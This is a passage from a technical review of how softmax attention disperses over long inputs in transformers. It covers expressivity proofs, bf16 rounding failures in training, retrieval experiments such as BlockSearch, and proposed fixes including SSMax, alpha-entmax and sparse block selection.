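| Mark 1s where the first layer found an earlier one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer attends to earlier marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer found something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5, where two 1s have already occurred. But it marks no more positions than the span allows, so the second layer can always find the mark.

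They prove that transformers of this kind, without position codes, can express exactly the properties definable by "this has occurred earlier" and its logical combinations. Brackets with a limited nesting depth fall outside this class. A small model can still handle them at the lengths in the previous section, because the proof only rules out a model that handles them at every length.

In their experiments, models generalised perfectly to longer strings on every task inside the class and consistently made errors on tasks outside it. Vanishing weights are very unlikely to explain those errors, because no experiment comes near 10⁴⁰ tokens. The theory may predict the results because the tasks it rules out are also hard to learn for other reasons.

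Fixed precision also narrows the gap between softmax and hard attention in theory. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) combines new proofs with those of Li and Cotterell to show that, without position codes, softmax attention, average-hard attention, and hard attention that picks the leftmost of any tied tokens all have the same power. Hard attention that picks the rightmost is strictly more powerful because it can find the most recent occurrence of something. Like the earlier results on hard attention, these concern what a type of model can compute, not how a particular trained head behaves.

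### Can 16 bits be enough?

Some theoretical constructions need far more precision than real models have. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, examine one that looks up a position i by encoding it as the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic every position matches itself best, but the margin shrinks quickly as i grows. Position 7 has a score of 1 with itself and 0.9997 with position 6. After rounding to bf16, position 6 scores higher, so the lookup returns the wrong item. The same error first occurs at position 8 in fp16, 61 in fp32 and 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic. Hard attention would fail too, because rounding changes which position has the highest score.

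Their own construction avoids close scores. It writes positions in binary, and the numbers passed between layers are only −1, 0 or 1. If the top score leads the next distinct score by β, the absolute differences between the softmax and hard-attention weights add up to at most

$$2ne^{-\beta}$$

The construction enlarges queries and keys until β is big enough. At 65,536 tokens, with a typical head size, this takes a factor of about 13. An MLP after each attention layer resets any entry within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that value, so errors from softmax and rounding do not build up.

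With these changes, bf16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the model must become deeper and wider in proportion to the logarithm of the context length. At the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, depth limits the construction to 65,536 tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein then tested whether precision or size limits trained models. They trained small transformers to write out each step of a search for a Sudoku solution. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly at lengths well below that. Switching from mixed-precision bf16 to full fp32 made almost no difference, but increasing the depth to eight layers removed the failure.

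This is good evidence that 16-bit rounding was not the limiting factor in that task. It is weaker evidence about exact counting, where the output differences are much smaller, and no evidence about 8-bit formats. The construction also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce such well-separated scores.

### Rounding during training

The clearest practical failures come from gradients. Qiu and Yao traced a sudden rise in loss in GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in bf16 to rounding errors. When several tokens tie for the top score, their unnormalised weights are all exactly 1, and the kernel adds their values without first scaling them down. If those values are mostly negative, rounding tends to push the sum further below zero. In one addition, −4.70399 becomes −4.71875. These errors tend to go in the same direction, so they build up in the model's weights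 instead of cancelling. Keeping the tied attention weights below 1 stabilised training.

Chen, Dong and colleagues found a slower failure in a model with 450 million parameters. Training looked normal for 25 billion tokens, then the gradient grew a thousandfold. Fixing a rounding error in the forward pass stopped the growth, but another remained in the backward pass. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the scores in an attention row sum to zero, so any component the keys share cancels. Rounding these gradients to bf16 leaves a small remainder in the sum, which the kernel multiplies by the keys.

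In their four-key example, every key has 65,536 as its first entry, so the first entry of the query's gradient should be zero. Rounding one score gradient from 1.0029 to 1 makes that entry −24.

This rounding error changed the scores the model learned, which made attention very sharp in two of the 24 layers. Typical scores in those layers reached 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 in the same model trained with accurate gradients, and almost every query put nearly all its attention on a single token. Restoring the zero sum after rounding kept the scores moderate and gave the same final loss as fp32 attention, but made each training step take 4.7% longer.

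## Does the spreading of attention explain failures in trained language models?

Attention weights fall on long inputs even in heads that work well, so a low weight in a failing model is weak evidence that dispersion caused the failure. If dispersion is the cause, the right token should still outscore its competitors, and the model should recover when researchers reduce the competitors' total weight. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tested both predictions on a model that retrieves documents. The test of the second prediction gave better evidence for dispersion than the test of the first.

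### A retriever that fails at 10,000 documents

BlockSearch is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads a set of documents, each with a random four-digit code, then a query, and has to write the code of the document that answers the query. Gollapudi and colleagues trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and passages, its recall (the percentage of queries for which its first answer was right) was 95.8% with 500 documents, 43.8% with 2,500 and 0.2% with 10,000. At 10,000 documents, counting its five best guesses instead of only the first did not raise recall.

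They looked for the cause in layer 19 of the model's 28 layers (counting from 0), where it settles on the first digit of the code. They measured how much of the layer's attention output came from the right document, as follows:

1. In each head, split the weighted sum of values into a part from the right document's tokens and a part from all other tokens.
2. Combine the parts across the 16 heads with the layer's own output matrix. This gives two vectors that add up to the layer's attention output.
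3. Divide the length of the right document's vector by the length of the whole output.

| Documents | Length of right document's part | Length of the rest | Length of whole output | Right document's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 0.01 |

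The lengths of the two parts don't add up to the length of the whole because the vectors point in different directions. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the whole output shrinks by 36%, while the part from the right document shrinks about 200-fold. Later layers still receive a vector of similar size, but almost all of it comes from the wrong documents.

### Did the right document lose weight or rank?

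The paper's abstract says that the right document's score stays high while the irrelevant documents take over the softmax denominator. Measurements in the paper's appendix only partly fit this account. They cover six heads in layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal. (Another six give every document about the same weight at any corpus size.)

In the six retrieval heads, the right document's median weight fell from 82% to 0.2%, so the ratio of its weight to the other documents' combined weight fell about 2,800-fold. A corpus 20 times larger would by itself reduce this ratio 20-fold and leave the right document with about 20% of the weight. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others.

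The heads' combined ranking also got worse as the number of documents grew. When the researchers added up the 16 heads' scores for each document, the right one came first for 97% of queries with 500 documents but only 1% with 10,000. Yet at every corpus size, at least one head in the layer gave the right document the top score for almost every query. That is a lenient test, because a different head may succeed on each query, while the layer's output combines all 16. A second model, trained in the same way from SmolLM2-360M, failed even this test. With 10,000 documents, no head in any given layer ranked the right document first for at least 85% of queries, so even hard attention would usually pick a wrong document in that model.

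The fall in score must come from a change in the query vector, because a document's keys barely depend on the size of the corpus. BlockSearch encodes each document separately, and a check showed that changing the codes makes almost no difference. By layer 19, the query already contains information that earlier layers gathered from the whole corpus. Dispersion in those layers could have damaged the query, and the poor ranking at layer 19 would then be a result of that earlier dispersion.

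### Changing the attention to test the diagnosis

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes. The first was an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that absorbs weight but has no value vector. The second multiplied all scores by a learned constant and the logarithm of the input length. Both required retraining. The third, routing, used the original model but restricted its later layers to attending to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at layer 16.

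The table gives recall on the largest corpora, which have 8,607 documents for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the others. HotpotQA has two right documents per question, and finding either counts. The last row shows a dense retriever, which turns the query and each document into one vector each and picks the document whose vector best matches the query's.

| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
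|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With sink | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| With log-length scaling | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| With routing | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| With scaling and routing | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Dense retriever | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

The diagnosis predicts the sink's small effect. Within a head, a sink reduces the weights of right and wrong documents by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio. The experiment is also a weak test because the researchers used the sink only during training. When they also used it at test time, recall on MS MARCO rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

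With 10,000 documents, log-length scaling raised the right document's median attention weight about 11-fold, but only to 1.9%. The next table shows this weight in the retrieval heads alongside recall on MS MARCO.

| Documents | BlockSearch: weight, recall | With sink: weight, recall | With scaling: weight, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10.2%, 43.8% | 10.0%, 45.2% | 14.2%, 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.8%, 18.8% | 2.8%, 21.2% | 5.7%, 33.8% |
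| 10,000 | 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.3%, 2.5% | 1.9%, 16.5% |

Within each row the documents are the same, and the models that put clearly more weight on the right document find it more often. The original model at 5,000 documents and the scaled model at 10,000 also have about the same weight and similar recall. This is good evidence that the weight matters, but the weights are medians over 100 queries, so they do not show whether the model failed on the queries where the right document had the least weight.

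Routing is the more informative test because it removes thousands of weaker documents but keeps the 256 highest-scoring ones, including the strongest competitors. On HotpotQA, it raised recall from 0.5% to 78.5%. That gain must come mainly from removing the weaker documents, which is hard to explain without dispersion.

Routing also helps to locate the damage. Layers 0 to 16 still attend to the whole corpus, yet on MS MARCO the right document was among the top 256 for 96% of queries and among the top 32 for 84%. The query was therefore still fairly good at layer 16, and most of the damage probably occurs from layer 17 onwards. However, training also used 256 documents, so routing removes both dispersion and any other problem caused by an unfamiliar number of documents.

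### Larger corpora contain more similar documents

Routing recovered far less on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, and the way Gollapudi and colleagues built the test helps to explain why. Each of the 400 queries contributes its right document and 24 hard negatives, which are documents that an embedding model rates as similar to the query but that are not the labelled answer. The smaller corpora contain all 400 right documents plus a random selection of the hard negatives. As the corpus grows 20-fold, from 500 documents to 10,000, the average number of a query's own hard negatives in it therefore grows 96-fold, from 0.25 to 24.

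| Documents | Query's own hard negatives (average) | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash | BlockSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 75.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 5.25 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 11.5 | 38.5% | 35.0% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 20.2% | 16.2% | 0.2% |

The dense retriever is a useful comparison because it picks a document without a softmax over all the documents. Adding documents cannot dilute its choice, but a similar document can still outscore the right one. Its recall on MS MARCO fell by 75 points, so most of BlockSearch's 96-point drop could have happened without dispersion. HotpotQA is much stronger evidence for dispersion, because the dense retriever lost only about 20 points there while BlockSearch lost nearly all its recall.

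The comparison is imperfect because an embedding model chose the hard negatives, which may make them especially difficult for a dense retriever. MS MARCO also has documents that answer a query but aren't labeled as relevant. The researchers filtered these out of their training data, but any that remain in the test corpora would lower every system's recall.

Gemini-3-flash, a Google model that the researchers tested without training it on the task, stays within about 4 points of the dense retriever at every size. Similar documents alone could therefore explain its fall from 95.0% to 16.2%. The researchers could access the model only through an API, so they could not examine its attention. If a model's architecture is undisclosed, people outside the company can't tell whether its layers use plain softmax attention over the whole input, as the dispersion theorem assumes, or attend to only part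 of it. They therefore can't identify the cause of a wrong answer on a long input from the answer alone.

Simple lookup tests can miss the effect of similar documents. MSA-4B, a retrieval model that is larger than BlockSearch and was trained on much longer inputs, scores near-perfectly at finding one odd sentence in a long text. But on MS MARCO, its recall fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an isolated target can keep its attention weight in a very long input, but a few close competitors can take most of it.

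*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of competition by comparing neutral filler with competing content. It finds that in long-context retrieval, competing content causes most of the loss that grows with length. It also relates attention on the evidence to failures in individual trials, which, according to the paper, earlier work on pretrained models had not done. If competitors cause errors by drawing attention weight away from the evidence, softmax is still part of the explanation, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of the risk of error.

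Some failures have little to do with length. In the LIMIT test, each query names something a person likes, and the model has to find that person's biography. BlockSearch found a correct document for only 35% of queries when searching 46 documents, far fewer than it saw in training. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* cites work in which a model retrieves the right information from a long input but still gets worse at solving the problem, which better attention to the evidence would not fix.

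### Attention outputs that vary less

Dispersion changes both the attention weights and what later layers receive. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proves that the variance of each entry of the attention output across inputs tends to zero as the input grows, because averages over more independent tokens vary less. The proof assumes a fixed query, tokens drawn independently from a finite vocabulary, and values that average zero.

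The previous sections described this convergence as an advantage for some averaging heads, because it makes their output easier to predict. But it harms lookups, because later layers depend on the output being different when the target is different.

Li and colleagues measured one entry of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 inputs at each length. For random tokens without position codes, its standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√n, or tenfold for an input 100 times as long. It also fell with position codes and with real sentences, which do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. These measurements confirm that the effect occurs in a trained language model, but they don't connect it to wrong answers, because a head that correctly averages its input would show the same decline.

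They then tested whether the change in the output's size causes errors. They trained small models, each with one attention head, on inputs of up to 16 items. The tasks were finding the maximum and looking up an entry in a dictionary. Neither depends on the order of the items, and the models had no position codes. In some models, they added layer normalisation immediately after attention, which keeps the size of the output vector roughly constant. If later layers failed mainly because the vector had become too small, accuracy should recover in these models.

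| Items | Maximum | Maximum, with normalisation | Dictionary | Dictionary, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

The improvement from normalisation was consistent over 100 training runs but small. At 4,096 items, normalisation recovered about 5 of the 55 points lost on the maximum task and 5 of the 61 lost on the dictionary task. Even this gain may come from sharper attention, which the models with normalisation also had. Normalisation can enlarge an average, but it cannot restore the target's contribution once the other items have swamped it. BlockSearch supports this, because its recall collapsed even though its attention output kept most of its length.

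### Positions that training never covered

A head can also fail on long inputs because its training did not include the later positions. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* compares this failure with dispersion in a one-layer model that has to copy the token just before the last one. Training used inputs of 8 to 16 tokens. Guessing would score 5% on the task.

With rotary position codes, accuracy fell gradually from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, while the correct position kept the highest average weight in every training run. Accuracy dropped to about 7% with learned absolute codes as soon as inputs exceeded the training length, and attention stayed on a position inside the trained range.

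The absolute model fails because it has a separate vector for each position, and the vectors beyond the 16th never receive a gradient. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large parameters. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer input, or reusing the last one, left accuracy at chance.

These results suggest a way to tell the two causes apart in a failing head. Under dispersion, the right token should keep the top score while its weight declines gradually. An untrained position code is more likely to make the head fail abruptly and attend to the wrong place. The distinction may be less clear in a large model with rotary codes. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* points out that two distant positions can contribute almost the same amount to a score, causing a head to confuse them.

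Untrained positions cannot explain the BlockSearch results. The model restarts its position codes at every document and always places the query at position 300, so a larger corpus adds no new positions. Its document labels could have caused a similar problem if they were numbered in order, as in earlier retrieval models, because a larger corpus would contain numbers the model never saw in training. When Gollapudi and colleagues used such numbers, recall on MS MARCO was close to zero at 5,000 documents. With random codes and otherwise the same training method, recall was 15.0%.

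Position can also affect attention within the trained range. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a U-shaped bias in which tokens near the beginning and end of an input get more attention whether or not they are relevant. The first tokens often act as sinks that absorb weight when nothing else matches strongly. In one comparison, a model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning and 41.4% after the paper's proposed training method. A low weight on the right token may therefore result from its position or from a sink, rather than from the number of competing tokens.

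### When attention becomes too concentrated

Attention can also fail by concentrating on too few tokens. The clearest examples come from in-context regression, where the input lists values of x with a function's value at each, and the model must predict the function's value at a new x.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines in this range, the mean squared error was about 0.00001. It rose to 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. That last figure is about 60% of the error from always answering zero. Ordinary least squares is exact in all these cases, so the models had not learned it.

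To measure how many tokens a head uses, they calculate its effective context size from the attention weights:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This equals n if n tokens share the weight equally, and 1 if one token has all of it. When the new x came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the average in the first layer fell to about 1.8. The gap between the top two scores grew as x moved further outside the training range. The formula for a target's weight on long inputs also applies here, but the growing gap leaves almost no weight for examples that the model needs.

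The evidence that this concentration causes the errors is weak. Dividing the scores by a higher temperature flattened the attention but did not restore accuracy, and strong flattening made large errors worse. Models trained with flatter attention from the start also failed outside the training range. The attention measurements come from tests that widen the range of x, while the main error curves come from tests that widen the range of the coefficients.

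Naim, Bolte and Asher identify the normalisation just before the output as a second cause, because it keeps predictions within fixed limits. Training without it removed the limits, but the error still reached 36 for coefficients between −10 and 10.

*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) shows over-concentration in a simpler task. Its models were trained on sequences of up to 40 ordinary random numbers to judge statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive". They also handled substantially longer sequences. But when a sequence contained the number 70, that number received almost all the attention, and the model answered that every number was positive. The same model still correctly classified individual numbers as negative. It represents each number as a fixed vector multiplied by that number, so large numbers can produce very large scores.

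Such extreme inputs are less likely in ordinary text because words come from a fixed vocabulary, although Naim, Bhar and colleagues also find significant differences in vector length between the tokens of a web corpus. Larger language models showed a different pattern on their task. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers but failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Llama 3.3 70B, which was given only a prompt with examples, also failed on longer sequences. These results alone do not show whether dispersion, position codes or something else caused the failures.

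Length and extreme values are also hard to separate when the inputs are numbers. The largest of 40 numbers from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.2, while the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A longer sequence from the same source spreads attention over more numbers, but it can also contain one large enough to draw most of the attention.

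## Can changes to attention keep selection sharp on long inputs?

Sharper attention can help a lookup when the target still has the top score. It helps much less when the head ranks the wrong token first, and it can reduce the accuracy of a head that should average over tokens. Researchers have tried rescaling the scores, removing competing tokens, and changing the softmax denominator or the head's output.

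### What sharpening can repair

Suppose that a head's target has a score of 5, one wrong token has a score of 6, and 10,000 other tokens have a score of 0. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, which is the same as lowering the temperature, changes the weights as follows:

| Scores multiplied by | Target | Wrong token | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 94.8% |
| 1.8 | 12.1% | 73.0% | 14.9% |
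| 3 | 4.7% | 95.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.005% | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

Mild sharpening increases the target's weight by suppressing the many weak tokens, but that weight peaks at about 12% and falls with further sharpening. The wrong token has more weight than the target at every setting.

Any sharpening harms an averaging head. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are commas and they score 0.1 higher than the rest. The head then computes a comma share of 0.216 instead of 0.2. Doubling the scores raises this to 0.234, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.40.

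### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) replaces the base e in softmax with the input length n:

$$a_j = \frac{n^{c s_j}}{\sum_k n^{c s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is a token's score and c is a constant that each head learns. This is the same as multiplying every score by c log n. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* shows that the score gap a target needs to keep its weight on long inputs is then 1/c, instead of 1 with the plain log n factor. A head that needs to average can therefore learn a small c.

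The logarithm came from an experiment in which a 162-million-parameter model learned a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithm plus a constant. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* later repeated this with separate multipliers for each head. The heads learned very different curves, and a logarithm fitted many of them poorly. This is expected if the right scaling depends on how a head's scores are distributed, as argued earlier.

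The main test of SSMax trained models on inputs of 1,024 tokens, made a large change to the frequencies of their rotary position codes, and then ran them on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens without further training. The loss (prediction error) rose sharply for the softmax model but stayed low for the SSMax model up to about ten times the training length. The change to the position codes also made the softmax model worse on short inputs, so part of SSMax's advantage may come from tolerating that change better.

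Adding SSMax to a finished model works less well. The experiment used c = 0.168, which makes the multiplier average 1 over the training lengths, but it is 0.39 at 10 tokens and 1.66 at 20,000. The modified model did worse on short contexts, probably because the small multiplier made its attention too flat. Switching to SSMax for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps worked almost as well as using it throughout.

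Some language models use a fixed factor instead of a learned one. Beyond 8,192 tokens, the original Qwen models multiply scores by log n/log 8,192. This amounts to SSMax with c = 0.11, so a target needs a lead of about 9 to keep its weight on ever longer inputs. If all competitors score the same distance below the target, the factor has this effect:

| Score gap | Weight at 8,192 tokens | At 131,072, no factor | At 131,072, Qwen's factor |
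|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 2% | 21% |
| 10 | 73% | 14% | 78% |

YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, multiplies scores by (0.1 log r + 1)² in its standard form, where r is the ratio of the new context length to the old one. For a 16-fold extension this is 1.63, which would give the target with a gap of 10 about 99% of the weight. Both factors are the same for every head, so they also magnify small score differences in heads that should average.

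Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, let the scaling depend on the query as well as the length. TabICLv2 is an open model that predicts missing values in tables. In the layers that compare rows, it multiplies each entry $q_i$ of the query by two learned factors:

$$\tilde q_i = q_i \, f_i(\log n)\,\bigl(1+\tanh g_i(q)\bigr)$$

The functions f and g are small MLPs, and the second factor always lies between 0 and 2. In a two-dimensional test, a model trained on tables of 1,024 rows had to classify 20 points near a single labelled example while the number of examples from other clusters rose to 15,000. Without scaling, accuracy collapsed. SSMax stayed accurate at larger sizes but fell substantially at the largest, while the query-dependent version stayed at 100%. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that one constant per head can be too rigid.

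### Setting the temperature from the weights

The adaptive temperature that Veličković and colleagues propose responds to how spread out a head's attention already is. It calculates the entropy H of the ordinary softmax weights and multiplies the scores by

$$\beta = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4$$

whenever this is greater than 1. The researchers fitted the polynomial to inputs on which the largest item did not have the top score. For each one, they found the temperature that gave the largest item the most weight, like the multiplier of 1.8 in the example above. They then added the formula to the trained maximum-finding head without changing its parameters.

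| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains from 64 items upwards are statistically significant but small. At 16,384 items, the method recovers 1.6 of the 86 percentage points the head has lost. One reason is that the wrong item sometimes has the top score in large sets. The polynomial may be another reason. With the published coefficients, β drops below 1 at an entropy of about 6, the entropy of equal weights on roughly 400 items, and the formula then leaves the weights unchanged.

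We also cannot use entropy to tell a lookup that has dispersed from an average that is working properly. If the comma head averages over 100 tokens, its entropy is about 4.6, so the formula multiplies its scores by 2.4. This raises the reported comma share from 0.216 to 0.241.

Veličković and colleagues ran a larger test on CLRS-Text, a set of 30 classic algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, written as text. Adding the formula to a trained language model did not work well. Numbers in CLRS-Text often span several tokens, so a head that puts all its weight on one token loses part of the number. Instead, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature in every head. The resulting model was more accurate on nearly all the tasks than Gemma 2B fine-tuned with ordinary softmax.

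The inputs for several of the exceptions, including Heapsort and Bubble Sort, take up much of the model's context, and Veličković and colleagues suggest that these inputs go beyond the range on which they fitted the polynomial. The results show that a model can learn to use the formula, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from sharper attention, because fine-tuning also changed the queries and keys.

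### Rescaling by distance

SSMax treats a token 10 places back in the same way as one 10,000 places back. As the context grows, the most recent tokens therefore lose weight to the far more numerous distant ones. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, aim to give similar total attention to each range of distances, such as 10 to 100 tokens back and 100 to 1,000. They change the score $s_t$ of a token t places back to

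$$s_t\sqrt{1+2\log(1+t/10)} \;-\; 2\log(1+t/10)$$

The first term spreads distant scores further apart, and the second lowers them all. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, a score of 0 becomes −9.2 and a score of 4 becomes 3.6. If the original scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected weight before normalisation falls roughly as 1/t, so each range has about the same expected total.

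Anson and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters on contexts of about 4,000 tokens and tested them on 64,000. They measured the loss on ordinary text. They also fine-tuned the models to retrieve numbers hidden in long texts, again using only the shorter contexts. In the table, p-RoPE is a version of rotary position codes that leaves out the slowest rotations.

| Method | Loss at 4,000 | Loss at 64,000 | Retrieval at 4,000 | Retrieval at 64,000 |
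|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.261 | 5.260 | 96.2% | 0% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 96.6% | 0% |
| RoPE with log-length scaling | 3.260 | 3.378 | 96.5% | 6.4% |
| p-RoPE with log-length scaling | 3.256 | 3.317 | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| p-RoPE with scale-invariant attention | 3.244 | 3.247 | 96.5% | 96.9% |

Retrieval works at 64,000 tokens when p-RoPE and log-length scaling are combined, but not with either alone. Rescaling can therefore appear useless when the position codes are also failing. ALiBi has the second-lowest loss at 64,000 tokens but retrieves almost nothing, so a low average loss doesn't show that a model can still retrieve distant information.

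Scale-invariant attention also makes lookups somewhat harder as the distance grows. A token 1,000 tokens back needs an original score of about 2.9 to end up above zero, and one a million tokens back needs about 4.7. Anson and colleagues tested the method only on models with up to 304 million parameters, all trained from scratch with it.

### Giving weak competitors no weight

α-entmax, introduced earlier as an alternative to softmax, gives each token the weight

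$$a_j = \bigl[(\alpha-1)s_j-\tau\bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and the threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Larger values of α give more zero weights, and the function approaches softmax as α falls towards 1.

Under this formula, a target gets all the weight if its score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 1.5. The target leads by 5 in the four-token lookup from the first section, so the output is exactly 10. Adding 400 tokens with a score of 0 leaves the output at 10, whereas softmax gives 6.99 for the same 404 tokens.

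Even with a smaller lead g, the target's weight cannot fall below

$$\bigl((\alpha-1)g\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

however many competitors there are. This is because a competitor has a weight above zero only if it clears the threshold, and the target must then clear it by at least (α − 1)g more. With α = 1.5 and a lead of 1, the minimum is 25%. If 1,000 competitors all score 1 below the target, α-entmax gives the target 28% of the weight and softmax gives it 0.3%.

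The zeros can also help prevent the representational collapse described earlier. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* gives a constructed example in which the vectors for two inputs that differ by one token stay apart at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, whereas with softmax they quickly converge.

With α-entmax, a head can ignore too many tokens on long inputs. The spread of normally distributed scores grows with the number of tokens, so at a fixed temperature an ever smaller share of them exceeds the threshold. The paper therefore multiplies the scores by a learned length factor, δ + β(log n)^γ. A negative γ makes attention less sparse on long inputs. With this factor, a model trained on 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy at about 65,000 tokens on a synthetic task of recalling the values that belong to given keys. The position codes contributed to this result, because combining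 heads that use ALiBi with heads that have no position codes improved every method in the comparison. α-entmax still has to compute every score, and it cannot use the standard softmax kernels.

### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

Top-k attention first selects the k highest-scoring tokens or blocks of tokens and then applies softmax to those alone. If a target is among k selected tokens and leads the others by g, its weight is at least

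$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-g}}$$

at any input length. With k = 2,048 and a lead of 10, this is 92%, compared with 2% for full softmax attention at a million tokens. Local attention also limits the number of competitors, but it rules out distant targets.

To save computation, many systems select blocks by comparing the query with a summary of each block. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) points out that dispersion can return at this step. Several heads often share one set of keys and values, so they have to read the same blocks. To choose those blocks, the existing methods NSA and InfLLMv2 apply softmax to the block scores in each head, average the results across the heads, and take the top k. *DashAttention* proves that this average disperses as the number of blocks grows, which can make the selection noisier. The proof does not show that the right block drops out of the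 top k, since that depends on the block's rank, not the size of its weight.

DashAttention instead selects blocks with α-entmax, so the number of selected blocks varies with the query. It then applies softmax to the tokens inside those blocks. The researchers adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to each method and tested it at 16,000 tokens. The sparse methods skipped about three quarters of the context. In the multi-key tasks, the text contains several key-value pairs and the model must retrieve the right one.

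| Method | Single needle | Multi-key 1 | Multi-key 2 | Multi-key 3 | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax attention | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 85.3 |
| DashAttention | 100 | 98 | 96 | 86 | 83.6 |
| InfLLMv2 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 52 | 78.9 |
| NSA | 100 | 60 | 34 | 12 | 55.0 |

The differences are largest on the harder multi-key tasks, as one would expect if noisy selection were the problem. But the methods also summarise blocks differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging step. Full attention still has the highest average, though a model trained with DashAttention scored higher (86.7) when it used full softmax attention at test time. So at this length, the main benefit of sparse attention is speed. DashAttention generated text up to 3.4 times as fast as a standard full-attention kernel.

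### Sinks and normalisation

An attention sink does little to recover a lost target, as the BlockSearch results showed. It is useful for letting a head output almost nothing when no token matches.

That default also weakens as the input gets longer. Suppose the sink scores 8 and every token scores 0. The sink takes 75% of the weight at 1,000 tokens but only 3% at 100,000. When there is no match, a head that contributes little on short inputs may therefore add an average of the whole text on long ones.

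Normalising the attention output addresses a different problem, in which the output is correct but too small. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) study the set complement task, where the model receives a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not in the list. They define precision as how much the output score of each absent token exceeds that of each token in the list. They prove that if a one-layer model with uniform attention has precision C on lists of one and two tokens and satisfies a balance condition, it is guaranteed a precision of 2C/s on lists of s tokens.

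The model therefore ranks the tokens correctly at every length, but its predictions become less confident as the list grows. With a vocabulary of 25 tokens and C = 10, the guaranteed margin is 10 for lists of two tokens and 1 for lists of 20. With a margin of exactly 1, the model would give the five tokens absent from a 20-token list only 40% of the total probability.

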